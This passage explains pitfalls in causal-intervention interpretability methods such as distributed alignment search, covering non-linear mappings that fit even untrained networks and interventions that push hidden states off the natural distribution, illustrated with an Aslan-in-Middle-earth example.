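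Both groups' work supports testing a direction on new examples. For factual questions, Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may just mean "return the other prompt's answer". A direction that was fitted to many Middle-earth and Narnia prompts and still worked on new names and a different question would be much harder to explain this way.

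### How flexible can the mapping be?

DAS looks for features along straight directions, but a network could encode a feature in a curved or more complicated way. We could allow for this by transforming the hidden state with any invertible function, swapping some of the transformed coordinates between inputs, and then reversing the transformation, but the test would then be uninformative. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak conditions, for any network and any algorithm, some transformation makes the network appear to implement the algorithm.

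One condition is that different inputs have different hidden states, which Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies is almost surely true of transformers. A sufficiently flexible function can then identify each input from its state, compute whatever the algorithm requires, and store the result in its own coordinate. In the Aslan test, the function could determine the fictional world even if the model had never done so.

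Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with randomly initialised language models, which had learned nothing. Using nonlinear transformations, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on the same kind of name task that Makelov and colleagues studied, meaning that every exchange changed the output as the algorithm predicted. The smallest trained models in the Pythia family also matched the algorithm, although they couldn't do the task.

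Restricting the transformation to linear functions avoids the problem. An untrained network is again a useful control, this time to see how well the same kind of transformation fits a network that has learned nothing.

Some features may not be linear, and a test restricted to linear transformations could miss them. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. But they found that the transformation needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, so the complexity of the required transformation may be more informative than whether one exists.

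### States the network doesn't normally produce

Interventions can also mislead by creating hidden states that no ordinary input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all states for a category lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre.

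Three common methods produced such shifts: adding the average difference between two groups, replacing states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and exchanging components with DAS. In each case, the distribution of altered states differed from the natural one by more than natural states differed among themselves.

A shift can't affect the output if the following layers ignore it, although it may still mislead someone studying the individual neurons. An unusual state causes a more serious problem when it activates a computation the network doesn't normally use. The output may then match the prediction for the wrong reason, as when the exchange in Makelov and colleagues' network made the second coordinate nonzero. An intervention can also change how the network would behave on other inputs without affecting the outputs the researchers check.

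Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that keeps the altered states closer to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the shift away from natural states without making the intervention less accurate. In small artificial tasks, a version that applied the penalty only to the relevant directions also improved results on unfamiliar inputs. They present this as a first step, since the penalty applies to harmless shifts as well as harmful ones.

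Keeping states natural can also conflict with the purpose of the test. The Aslan intervention is meant to put a Narnia character in Middle-earth, which few texts do. We could write texts that do, such as "In this story, Aslan lives in Middle-earth", and check whether the altered state resembles the states they produce in the model. If it does, and the model gives the same answers in both cases, the intervention has probably changed the fictional world rather than activated an unrelated computation.
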